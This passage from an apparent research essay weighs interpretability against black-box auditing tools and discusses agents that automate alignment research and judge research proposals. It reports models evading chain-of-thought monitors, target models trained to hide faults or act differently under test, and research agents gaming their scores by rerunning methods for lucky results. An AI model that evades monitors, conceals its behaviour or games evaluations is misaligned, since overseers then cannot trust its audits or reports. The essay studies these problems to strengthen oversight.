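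Karvonen and colleagues still consider these tools valuable because they give evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. Auditors also tend to follow up on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE. To show what the tools add, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future investigations separate what the transcript shows from what only the tool revealed. If developers did this routinely, they would soon have a record of how often each tool contributes something new in real audits.

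Black-box methods also deserve more money under this hypothesis, since scaffolded black-box tools gave the largest gains in AuditBench. But relying on them alone would be risky. OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade monitors that read their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. OpenAI concluded that auditing techniques beyond reading this reasoning are important. A group that had stopped all work on model internals would have few other ways to audit models that learned to control what they write.

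### Present tools or the whole approach

How much money to move away from interpretability depends on how widely the negative results apply, and early readers of the AuditBench results disagreed about this. One reader, already fairly pessimistic about interpretability, was still surprised that training the targets not to confess had weakened white-box tools about as much as black-box ones, although nobody had trained the targets against white-box tools. This reader took the result as meaningful evidence against using interpretability to audit models, but allowed that it might still help detect a model with coherent hostile goals.

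Another reader accepted the finding but distinguished today's best white-box methods from all possible ones. Researchers have explored only a small share of the possible methods, so this reader thought the results should mainly lower confidence in the current tools. The reader granted that the results also count somewhat against looking for new tools, because considerable effort has already gone into this kind of work and has produced little.

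The second position seems right about AuditBench, where most of the white-box tools returned fixed output from 50 prompts. CHIVE is harder to dismiss on those grounds because its agents could choose where to look. But all three of its tools read activations, so it provides little evidence about tools that change activations or trace causes through the network.

There is an older disagreement about what interpretability is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the survey that calls uplift for agents an open challenge, distinguishes several research orientations, including pragmatic interpretability, which works on practical safety tasks, and ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms. Marks's proposal to judge auditing tools by how much they help agents is pragmatic. The proposal's main advantage is that a tool can fail the test. For example,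 a feature that responds to programming contests looks like a success in a demonstration, and only an agent's failure to find the hardcoded answers shows how little the feature helped.

The case for basic understanding is that its uses may come much later and in a form nobody planned. For example, according to the survey, sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of research into sparse coding, including work from 1996, long before large language models existed. A funder who judged that research by whether it improved audits would have cancelled it. Fully understanding a mechanism might also let an auditor predict what a model will do in situations nobody can test.

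However, a possible later benefit is a poor reason to give an auditor a tool now. The survey itself raises doubts about whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. It seems sensible to require uplift from anything presented as an auditing tool, and to judge basic research by whether its explanations correctly predict how networks behave. Researchers could then pursue ambitious work without having to claim that it already improves audits.

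### Agents that look for better methods

Agents may soon do some of the tool-building themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the result for the others to build on. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated

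share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that improved some benchmarks but left one at its original score therefore got zero.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. These methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

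The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

When a fault can be scored, the agent doesn't need to be stronger than the model it works on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, testing over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. This raised the model's alignment score in Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a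 strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, for about $18,000.

A tool's uplift is also a score, so agents could search for auditing tools in much the same way. The obstacle is the compute required. Testing 150 candidate tools as thoroughly as AuditBench tests one would take 134,400 investigations, and the investigators alone would write more than three billion tokens. Even with that much testing, if none of the 150 tools had any real effect, the best would appear to raise success by about four points through luck, so the agents would need to check the best tool on new targets.

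They would therefore have to screen most candidates with a static evaluation first, and whether that works depends on the cause of the usefulness gap. If the losses are recoverable, selecting for a higher static score leads to a tool that future agents can use. If the information is redundant, the search could produce tools that score highly by clearly restating the conversation. Claude Fable 5 tuned CHIVE's tools overnight and produced no uplift, but it could change only the prompts and settings. An agent that could change what a tool measures would have more room to improve it.

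Agents also exploit weaknesses in how they are scored. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed. In 26 of those cases, an agent reran the same method, hoping to score better by chance, and one of these reruns reached the top three of its leaderboard. This trick would work well on uplift, which is noisy unless researchers do hundreds of runs.

New or rare faults are a bigger difficulty because agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test, but an auditor would have to find those examples first. If agents can repair a known fault in a day or two, finding unknown ones becomes the slower part of the work, and auditing tools become more valuable.

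The quality of agent-built tools will be hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The risk is highest on tasks where human judgement is unreliable, because mistakes there go unnoticed. Checking a tool that writes fluent descriptions of activations is one such task, since nobody can look up what an activation means. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact, also stresses the need for tools to inspect such research and judge whether its results are useful.

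### Choosing research without a score

Somebody still has to decide which kinds of tools are worth a search, and agents are much worse at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found that Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' choices between safety proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and where the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

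Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' judgments seemed to depend too much on how directly each one answered it. A funder would care more about whether the project is likely to work and whether its result would matter.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the humans had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another commenter estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Human judgement was also weak before the discussions, when researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

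General ability doesn't predict these scores well. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are at the frontier on general benchmarks for agents. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that, with a shortcut removed, scores have declined over time and fallen below chance, especially for OpenAI's models. Zvi suggests that models may have a different research philosophy from the people who set the answers. That would explain a score clearly below 50%, which a model couldn't get by guessing. But with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

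The results in TasteVal were very different. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts there on efficiency, at roughly a thirtieth of their average cost per run, but it had a fixed problem and a score to work with. For now, agents seem better suited to improving a particular tool against a reliable test than to deciding between autoencoders and causal tests, which they seem to do poorly. Experts' first impressions are not much better, so a small experiment that measures uplift is a better guide than the opinion of either.

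### Investments that pay either way

Access to activations is worth providing under both hypotheses. If the losses are recoverable, stronger agents will need this access to use current tools. If information is missing, researchers will need it to develop new tools for reading activations and to test causes by changing them. Outside auditors should also have access to earlier copies of the model, because of the blind spots that Fornasiere and colleagues found. They should be able to run their own prompts, which AuditBench's fixed white-box output did not allow.

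Varied test targets are also worth building whichever outcome occurs. Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised against a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised. Tool developers run the same risk if all their targets come from one method of planting behaviours. A varied set would include targets with nothing hidden, targets whose faults arose by accident, and some that change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test. Developers could use this set to train agents and to identify tools that detect only the traces of artificial training.

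Researchers should also rerun the benchmarks with each new agent. They can't extrapolate from general progress, because scores on TASTE did not rise along with the models' other abilities. On AuditBench, testing one new agent with and without a single tool would take 1,792 runs and about 45 million tokens of agent output. Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 already exist, so the first rerun with a stronger agent would complete the comparison.
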